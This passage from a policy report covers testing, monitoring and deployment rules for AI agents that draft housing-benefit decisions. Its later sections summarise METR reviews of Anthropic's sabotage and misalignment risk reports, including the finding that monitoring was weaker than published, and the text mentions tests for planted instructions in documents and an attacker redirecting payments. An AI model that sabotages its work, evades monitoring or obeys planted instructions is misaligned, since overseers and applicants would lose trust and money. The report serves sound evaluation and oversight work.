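At an event in October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, said that his agency could no longer keep a person in the loop because "we just don't have the resources anymore" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). He wants agents to do the work and report back, but would let them run without a person only under certain conditions, including minimal privileges, a sound risk management framework and continuous monitoring of networks and tools. At the same event, Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, favoured keeping people in the loop because of the security threat from AI.

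Rojas has a point about the cost of review. If an officer spends ten minutes on each of the council's 20,000 applications, that takes about 3,300 hours a year, roughly the work of two full-time staff. But his conditions mainly address security. Network monitoring would not detect a wrongful refusal, because the agent is allowed to draft refusals and the letter would look like any other.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues for keeping human oversight because agents can make damaging or irreversible mistakes. It concludes that people need to supervise agents while they work, because testing before release cannot cover everything a flexible agent might do and people who review only the output miss some kinds of error. The experiments above weaken the case for review as agencies usually do it, but they do not show that an agent would do better alone. Even reviewers who catch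 only 39 per cent of errors prevent some harm, provided they don't spoil many correct drafts.

The council could compromise by requiring approval for only some actions. The agent could send reminders about missing documents without approval, since a mistaken reminder is easy to correct. Officers would still have to approve refusals and changes to payments. The law may also require a person to be involved in some decisions.

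Lijo offers a way to estimate when checking stops being worthwhile. In a simple model of checking, the threshold is an error rate of

k / (m − r)

where k is the average time it takes to find an error, m is the later cost of a missed error and r is the cost of repairing one found in time, all in minutes. If these are 10, 510 and 10 minutes, the threshold is 2 per cent. By the rule of three, the council would need about 150 audited drafts without an error to show that the agent is below it. If a missed error costs ten times as much because a family falls behind on rent, the threshold drops to about 0.2 per cent and the council needs about 1,500 such drafts.

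An AI reviewer could reduce the cost, but it needs the same testing. When Lijo told an AI reviewer that the drafting system made a tenth as many errors as it really did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5 per cent of briefs, compared with none when it was given the true error rate.

### Monitoring after release

Monitoring starts with records that let someone reconstruct a case. For each application, the council should log:

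- the versions of the model, instructions, tools and benefit rules;
- every document the agent opened, every tool call and every result;
- the agent's draft, the officer's changes and the time spent on review;
- the final decision, any appeal and its outcome.

Tabassi and colleagues want audit trails to include the alternatives an agent considered and its reasons. They leave open how much detail to record, because too much would overwhelm the people reading it.

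Each month, experienced officers should recheck a random sample of closed cases without seeing the agent's draft. Suppose they recheck 100 cases and raise an alarm if at least ten are wrong. If the true error rate is 5 per cent, they will raise a false alarm about once every three years. If the rate doubles to 10 per cent, they have a 55 per cent chance of noticing in the first month and an 80 per cent chance within two. The council should also recheck cases that look unusual, such as refusals an officer approved in under a minute, but exclude them when estimating the error rate.

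Appeals can reveal types of error that the council did not think to look for. But people rarely appeal when they receive too much money, and many who receive too little don't know it or give up. Appeals also arrive months after the decision. Fewer appeals may mean that decisions have improved, or that the agent has stopped including the appeal deadline in its letters. The council should track both the number of appeals and the share that succeed, and read the appeal decisions.

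**Incident reports.** Staff need a simple way to report harm and near misses, such as a letter that an officer stopped before it went to the wrong address. One named person should have the authority to switch the agent off. The council should turn each incident into a test case for later versions of the agent.

Some changes should trigger a new test even if nothing has gone wrong. Cressman (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Playbook*, a guide for American state and local agencies, includes a section on types of change and how to review them. The council could set its own rules:

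| Change | What the council should repeat |
|---|---|
| New model or version | The full set of tests, then a period beside staff |
| New instructions | Accuracy and reliability tests, and the paired harmful and harmless requests |
| New tool or wider permission | Safety and security tests of the whole system |
| New benefit rules | Accuracy tests with newly calculated answers |
| New form or type of document | Document-reading tests and a test for planted instructions |
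| Fewer officers, or a new review screen | Seeding of known errors |

The last row is easy to forget because the software stays the same. If staff cuts reduce review time from ten minutes to four, officers may catch far fewer errors, and the pilot's results no longer apply to the system in use. Suppliers may also change a model without notice, so the council should regularly rerun a small, fixed set of cases, for example every week.

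### Long runs and multiple agents

The Brookings and Carnegie Mellon workshop did not settle how to evaluate agents that work for a long time. Tabassi and colleagues say that most tests last minutes or hours, whereas agents may run for a week unaided within a few years. Over that time, an agent builds up information from its earlier steps, and its errors can compound. If the council's agent handles a claim for a year and records the wrong number of children in January, every later award may be wrong even though each calculation is correct.

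The council could test this by planting a false entry in the agent's memory and checking later whether the agent still has it, uses it or corrects it. But a realistic test of a year-long claim could take a year, by which time the supplier will probably have replaced the model. The council could simulate the year faster in a sandbox, but simulated applicants are poor substitutes for real ones even in short conversations. Until better methods exist, the council could have the agent restart from the official record each month, which limits how long an error in its memory can last.

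Testing agents separately may not predict how they behave together. Tenants and landlords might soon use their own agents to correspond with the council. A tenant's agent might resend the same contract whenever the council's agent asks for a newer one, without either telling a person that the claim was stuck. Tabassi and colleagues call for research on how to evaluate both individual agents and the network, and suggest that continual monitoring may reveal patterns that are hard to foresee. As a simple start, the council could log whether a person or an agent sent each message, and pass a case to an officer after a fixed number of exchanges.

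## How test results enter a decision to deploy

After testing, the council has a score, an interval around it and a file of errors, and someone must decide whether the agent may handle real applications. Government rules mostly specify who decides and what that person must do first. They leave it almost entirely to the agency to decide how many errors are acceptable.

### Rules for US federal agencies

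In April 2025, Russell Vought, director of the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), issued the main rules on federal agencies' use of AI in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. The memorandum sets extra duties for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on matters such as people's rights, safety or access to housing. OMB presumes that this includes AI used to decide on applications for federal benefits and public housing. A system stays in the category even if a person approves each decision.

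An agency must test a high-impact system and complete an impact assessment before deploying it. The assessment compares the expected benefit with the existing process and covers data quality, costs, effects on rights and dates for reassessment. Someone in the agency who had no part in developing the system reviews the assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk. After deployment, the agency must monitor the system, train its operators and, where appropriate, offer people affected a human review and an appeal.

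M-25-21 doesn't specify a test, sample size or maximum error rate. An agency must have a plan to stop using a system that falls below "an appropriate level" of performance, but it chooses the level itself. If the agency can't inspect the model, it may query the service and observe the outputs, or give test data to the vendor and obtain the results. Giving the vendor the data is risky because the vendor could tune the product on the test cases. OMB separately encourages agencies to check for this.

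Pilots of limited scale and duration are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. The chief AI officer can also waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or seriously impede critical operations. An agency can also determine in writing that a use in one of the listed categories is not high-impact. It might do this for an agent that only assembles the case file, arguing that the decision is based on the judgement of the officer deciding the case, even though that officer sees only what the agent put in the file.

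Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using the system. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports mixed results from inquiries to 28 agencies. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the required information for 90 high-impact uses and withdrew four others from deployment. NASA said its only high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its public inventory showed that the independent review was unfinished. The Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Energy reclassified some uses as not high-impact. The reclassification may have been correct, since one of the uses was a general office assistant, but it ended the duty to test without requiring a test result.

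Money may also affect how well agencies comply. The Federation of American Scientists warns that agencies with few resources, including those whose tools most affect people on low incomes, may struggle to build the same safeguards as wealthier agencies.

The White House's list of memoranda included no successor to M-25-21 in early July 2026, and the high-impact category was still in use in late August. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that the Office of Personnel Management advised at that time that tools supporting the evaluation of job applicants probably fall outside the category.

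### What an agency can ask of a vendor

Under Vought's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), known as M-25-22, agencies buying AI should seek tests "where practicable" in conditions close to those of real use, including on their own networks. OMB also encourages contracts that specify results, so that an agency can check a vendor's claims before buying and monitor performance afterwards. The council could require in its contract that the agent stay below a stated rate of silent errors on cases the supplier has never seen.

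A further memorandum, M-26-04 (Vought's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, 2025), implements an executive order on politically neutral AI. It requires agencies to ask vendors of language models for an acceptable use policy, user guides, a way to give feedback, and a model, system or data card. These cards often include benchmark scores, and agencies may also ask for others, such as accuracy on ambiguous questions. An agency can learn more about the model from these documents, but not how an agent built on it reads payslips. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

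Testing has to continue after purchase because agencies often buy AI as a service that the vendor keeps changing. Officials told GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, that early testing and continuous evaluation are among their main difficulties in buying AI. GAO also notes concerns that a model's performance may degrade over time.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the whole federal government, tried to address this with a standard contract clause. According to GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh*, the first draft would have let the government run automated assessments at any time with its own benchmarks. Industry objected, and GSA published a narrower draft in June 2026. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that contractors would not have to disclose source code, model weights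 or trade secrets. The new draft distinguishes between firms in four roles: developing the model, hosting it, configuring it and delivering the finished product. A change by any of these firms could invalidate an old test result, so an agency should secure the right to be told of changes and to test again.

### The EU, Canada, the UK and Australia

The European Union's AI Act classifies systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits as high-risk, so it would cover the council's agent if the council is in the EU. The duties for such systems will apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved the date but left the duties on risk management, data governance and human oversight unchanged (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). The Act's transparency rules, such as telling people they are dealing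 with an AI system, have applied since 2 August 2026. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the Act will take full effect in 2028.

The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring a pass mark. Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to define metrics and probabilistic thresholds suited to the system's purpose, then test the system against them. But the provider chooses the thresholds, and for benefits systems it also assesses its own compliance, with no outside body involved. A public body that uses the system must assess its effects on fundamental rights before first use, assign competent people to oversee it, and keep its logs.

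According to *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026), an organisation takes on a provider's duties if it substantially modifies someone else's AI system or repurposes it for a high-risk use. A council that builds a casework agent from a general-purpose model would probably take on these duties as well as its own and have to set and defend the thresholds itself.

Raposo (2026) regrets the delay for a different reason. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* argues that the demands on high-risk systems are excessive and that the EU has postponed them instead of fixing them.

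Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making uses a questionnaire about likely impact to sort federal systems into four levels. Departments must test for bias and unintended results, and at the two highest levels a person must make the final decision. The questionnaire measures how much harm a system could do, not how well it works. Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard requires central government departments to publish information about their tools but does not set a minimum accuracy. Australia's addendum on agents is more specific about what to evaluate, but it does not set pass marks either.

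| Rule | What it requires on testing | Who sets the pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| US: M-25-21 | Testing before deployment and monitoring afterwards | The agency |
| US: M-25-22 | Realistic tests before purchase, where practicable | The agency, in the contract |
| US: M-26-04 | Requests for vendors' documents; further test scores optional | Nobody |
| EU AI Act | Tests against thresholds defined in advance | The provider |
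| Canadian directive | Tests for bias and unintended results | The department |
| British standard | Published information about the tool | Nobody |
| Australian addendum | Evaluation of the agent, its tools, environment and memory | The agency |

None of these rules specifies a benchmark. That is reasonable because few existing benchmarks resemble public-sector work, but it means two agencies can comply fully and still have evidence of very different strength.

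### Shared testing services

The US government has begun to build services that agencies can share. One is GSA's USAi, a secure platform where federal staff can use chat, programming and summarising tools from different suppliers, compare models and track how their colleagues use them. More than 25 agencies were using it in June, and GSA planned to add 16 by the end of the year (Bordoloi, 2026, *GSA Plans to Expand AI Evaluation Platform to 16 More Federal Agencies*). It has been free, but GSA planned to start charging agencies in fiscal year 2027, which began in October.

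USAi is useful for ruling out unsuitable models, but it leaves a gap when an agency has to test a finished agent.

An agreement between GSA and CAISI may narrow that gap. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (18 March 2026) announces plans for guidelines for assessing systems before deployment and tools for measuring their performance afterwards. GSA says that CAISI will help it choose and interpret benchmarks and test models in real federal workflows, and that other agencies will get checklists. The announcements give no dates for any of this.

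NIST's AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), launched in July 2026, addresses contamination by not releasing the test data. An organisation submits a dataset and a task, developers submit models, and NIST runs the tests. In its road map, NIST (2026) plans to publish each model's scores with measures of uncertainty and eventually to offer hundreds of tests, some on sensitive government data. A benefits agency could submit scanned payslips and learn how well leading models read them.

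An agency may have to wait for NIST's AITE programme to produce results relevant to its decision to deploy an agent. The programme began with three tests and results from one model. All three tests involve image analysis by vision-language models, in quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*. In the early phases, NIST will choose datasets partly by how easy they are to add. The programme tests models, not complete agents.

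### A decision with 15 silent errors

Suppose the council joins its neighbours in a shared benefits office that decides 10,000 applications a month. The office tests the agent on 500 cases and finds 15 silent errors, which is 3 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 1.8 to 4.9 per cent. At 3 per cent, the agent would make 300 silent errors a month, but the true figure could be from 183 to 489.

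An officer reviews every draft, so not all of these errors will reach applicants. Under the present process, without the agent, officers make about 150 wrong decisions a month. Whether the agent improves on this depends on how many of its errors they catch:

| Share of errors caught | Errors remaining per month | Range from the test |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 120 | 73–196 |
| 50% | 150 | 92–245 |
| 30% | 210 | 128–342 |

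With a catch rate of 60 per cent, the best estimate is 30 fewer wrong decisions a month, but the range includes 150, so the test does not establish whether the agent would reduce errors. Still, if every error rate seemed equally likely before the test, there is now a nearly four in five chance that the agent would reduce them. The office has to decide whether those odds are good enough, because no statistical method can determine that.

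The ranges in the table are too narrow because they leave out uncertainty in the catch rate. If officers caught 60 of 100 planted errors, including that uncertainty widens the range for the remaining errors from 73–196 to about 70–210. The figure of 150 is also an estimate. If auditors got it by rechecking 2,000 past decisions and finding 30 wrong, the true number could be between 105 and 213. The catch rate can also change after the decision. Staff cuts like those Will reports at the US Department of Agriculture could move the office from the top row of the table to the bottom one, even if the agent stays the same.

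The total can also hide who bears the errors. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 applicants have limited English and half of the agent's 300 silent errors fall on them. Their error rate is 15 per cent, compared with 1.7 per cent for everyone else. If officers catch 60 per cent in both groups, and present errors are spread evenly, the result is:

| Applicants | Wrong decisions now | Wrong decisions with the agent |
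|---|---|---|
| 1,000 with limited English | 15 | 60 |
| 9,000 others | 135 | 60 |
| All | 150 | 120 |

The office would make fewer mistakes overall, but applicants with limited English would suffer four times as many as before. A 500-case test can reveal a gap this large if someone records applicants' language and sorts the errors by it. With about 50 such applicants in the sample, the office might find 8 errors among them and 7 among the other 450. The confidence intervals for the two error rates, roughly 8 to 29 per cent and 0.8 to 3.2 per cent, don't overlap.

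### More testing, narrower tasks, less autonomy or refusal

More testing would help if the office is unsure only about the agent's error rate. At a 60 per cent catch rate, the agent must make silent errors in fewer than 3.75 per cent of cases to improve on the present process. If its true rate is 3 per cent, the office needs about 3,700 cases for an 80 per cent chance of showing that the rate is below this limit, with a 5 per cent risk of passing an agent that is exactly at the limit. At half an hour per case, checking the answers would take 1,850 hours, about a year's work for one officer. This would give the office a precise estimate of the average error rate but would not resolve the problem with limited English.

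The office could instead have officers handle applications from people with limited English themselves and use the agent only for the rest. At the test's rate of 7 errors in 450 cases, about 56 wrong decisions a month would remain among the agent's applications after review. Officers would make another 15 among the applications they handle alone. The total would be about 71, with a range of about 42 to 129, so even the upper end is below 150.

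This looks like the best option on these numbers, but the office chose which group to exclude after seeing the errors, so some of the improvement may be luck. It should confirm the result on new cases, and it must make sure that the excluded applicants don't wait longer for their money. The calculation still assumes that officers catch 60 per cent of errors. If they caught only 30 per cent, the upper end would be about 215.

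With less autonomy, the agent might only ask for missing documents and point out where the payslips and the income register disagree, while officers work out the award themselves. The agent could still mislead an officer by failing to point out a discrepancy, so the office would have to test how many it misses. Officers would also save less time.

Not deploying the agent also harms people, because the 150 wrong decisions a month and the present waiting times continue. It is still the right choice if the catch rate is close to 30 per cent, or if the agent's errors are much worse than officers' errors. An office that replaced 150 small overpayments with 120 wrongful refusals would make fewer errors but leave more families struggling to pay their rent. The office should therefore weight errors by the harm they do, and if it decides not to deploy, it should state what test result would change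 that decision.

### Choosing tasks by readiness

An office that wants a narrower task can use *Making AI Work for Government* to choose one. This framework, from the World Economic Forum, the Global Government Technology Centre in Berlin and Capgemini, scores 70 government functions on the public value an agent could add and the complexity of deploying one responsibly. Ommundsen reports that half of them have high or medium readiness. Appointment management, document validation and public information score particularly well because they follow rules and occur in large numbers.

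The framework would steer the office towards using agents to check documents before using them to decide awards, which fits the error figures above. But it gives one score to each function, so two products that validate documents get the same score even if one misreads foreign payslips. The scores are also global, and Ommundsen acknowledges that digital infrastructure, staff skills, regulation and public trust vary from place to place. Under the framework, governments therefore adjust the scores with local knowledge, start with small pilots and repeat the assessment regularly.

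Ommundsen's own opening example goes well beyond document validation. In it, someone applies for housing benefit on a Sunday evening, and by Monday morning agents have checked the documents, assessed eligibility and approved the claim without any employee logging in. Given the test results above, a system that worked this way would send out all 300 silent errors a month.

### Assurance cases

An assurance case is a structured argument, based on evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Engineers have long written them for railways and nuclear plants. The writer states a main claim, divides it into smaller claims that would together establish it, and gives the evidence, assumptions and known doubts for each.

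The office's main claim might be that, for applications from people who don't need language help, an agent that drafts awards for officers to approve will lead to no more wrong decisions than the present process. It could support the claim like this:

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The agent makes silent errors in fewer than 3.75 per cent of these cases | A second test on new cases | Next year's applications may differ |
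| Officers catch at least 60 per cent of them | Planted errors | Real errors may be harder to spot |
| No group does worse than now | Errors sorted by group | Some groups have few cases |
| An attacker can't redirect a payment | The agent has no payment tool; testers attacked a full copy of the system | An officer may approve a manipulated draft |
| The office will notice if results get worse | Monthly rechecks; a named person who can switch the agent off | Rechecks may stop when staff are short |

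The format makes gaps easy to see. If nobody has measured the catch rate, the main claim has no support, even if the agent is very accurate. The format also shows which evidence a change undermines. For example, a fall in staff numbers undermines the evidence on the catch rate. An impact assessment under M-25-21 would contain much of the same material, but it is a list of topics, and an agency can cover them all without showing that the evidence supports the decision.

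The people who write assurance cases usually want to deploy the agent, and an impressive structure can distract from weak evidence. Each case therefore needs a reader whose job is to look for flawed claims.

AI developers have started to publish arguments of this general kind about their models. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argued in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the risk of autonomous actions by Anthropic's models contributing substantially to a later catastrophe was very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic released the report with an internal review and an independent review by METR.

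### How far to rely on developers' own tests

An agency can't repeat most of a developer's tests, so it has to judge how far to trust the results. METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports are useful because METR saw material that the public did not. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), for which Anthropic supplied an unredacted version, found that the report generally presented the evidence clearly but could have used more analysis in places. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a different report's section on AI that automates research and expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

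In October 2026, METR published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had argued that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (models that pursue aims their developer did not intend) was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

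The review covers catastrophic risks rather than work such as payslips, and it does not show that Anthropic's accuracy scores are wrong. But two of its findings also apply to ordinary purchases. First, a developer can reach the right conclusion on weak evidence, and a buyer who reads only the conclusion can't tell that the evidence is weak. Second, a safety result that depends on the model being unable to do something may not hold for the next release.

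A developer that allows outside review gives a buyer more to go on than one that publishes a favourable summary and allows no review, so it would be unfair to trust Anthropic less for letting an outsider look. Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic in a similar exercise for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of agents used inside the companies. METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, it had left out nothing important to its conclusions at the companies' request. Such a statement is worth looking for, because readers can use it to judge whether the public evidence is enough to support the conclusion.

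For the office, developers' tests can narrow the choice of model, but no developer knows how many errors the office's staff will catch.

### Should the law set thresholds?

The main argument for mandatory thresholds is that an agency which chooses its own pass mark can choose one that its product meets. The office in the example might want no more than 2 per cent silent errors before the test, then decide afterwards that 3 per cent is tolerable. A legal limit would prevent this. Suppliers would also know what to aim for, and an applicant's lawyer could hold the agency to the limit. The reclassifications in the US show that agencies sometimes use their discretion in ways that reduce their duties.

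An acceptable error rate is hard to set. A rate of 3 per cent might be fine for sorting mail but terrible for evictions. An agent could also meet a limit on the average error rate while failing 15 per cent of applicants with limited English. Suppliers would probably focus on whatever the limit covers and neglect the rest, as NFHA and its partners fear will happen with NIST's guide.

A threshold without a required sample size can favour suppliers who run weak tests. Suppose the law accepts any agent that makes silent errors in at most 3 per cent of test cases, and an agent's true error rate is 4 per cent. The agent has about a 15 per cent chance of passing a test with 500 cases, but a 43 per cent chance with 100 cases. If the supplier may try three times, with 100 new cases each time, the chance of passing at least once is about 81 per cent. A workable rule would have to apply the limit to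 the upper end of the confidence interval, not to the measured error rate, and require suppliers to report every attempt.

Regulating how agencies set the threshold is more promising. The law could require each agency to publish its threshold before testing, justify it by comparison with the present process, and meet it for every large group of applicants. Article 9 of the EU AI Act already requires thresholds in advance, but it lets the provider set them, and the provider benefits from low ones. Comparison with the present process would also give an agency with a bad record an easy target. The law could also need to set a fixed minimum where a mistake can make someone lose their home.

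### Should the tester be independent?

The argument for independent testing is based on findings like METR's and on the fact that suppliers and agencies both want a good result. M-25-21 requires a reviewer who did not develop the system, but that person works for the same agency and may report to the official who wants to deploy it. An outside reviewer with access to the full evidence is freer to oppose deployment.

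Independent evaluation is expensive and does not guarantee a good test. An outside firm would still depend on the office's help and would know less than the officers about housing benefit. If the supplier pays the firm, or the firm depends on repeat business, it may be independent only in name. There are too few qualified evaluators to serve every council, and a compulsory review could delay a useful agent for months while the present process keeps making 150 wrong decisions a month. Raposo's complaint about excessive demands applies especially to small public bodies.

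Most of these objections are weaker if the outside check is small and aimed at the points where the agency's interest is strongest. An auditor could draw the test cases, hold the answers until the agent has finished, and recheck a sample of the officers' scoring. That would take days rather than months, and the office would still do most of the work. Neighbouring councils could exchange auditors, or a national body could provide them, as NIST holds the data for AITE. The office could reasonably skip the outside check for an agent that only sends reminders. If the agent drafts refusals, the office would find it hard to defend a decision in which the same people built the agent, chose the cases, set the pass mark and accepted the risk.
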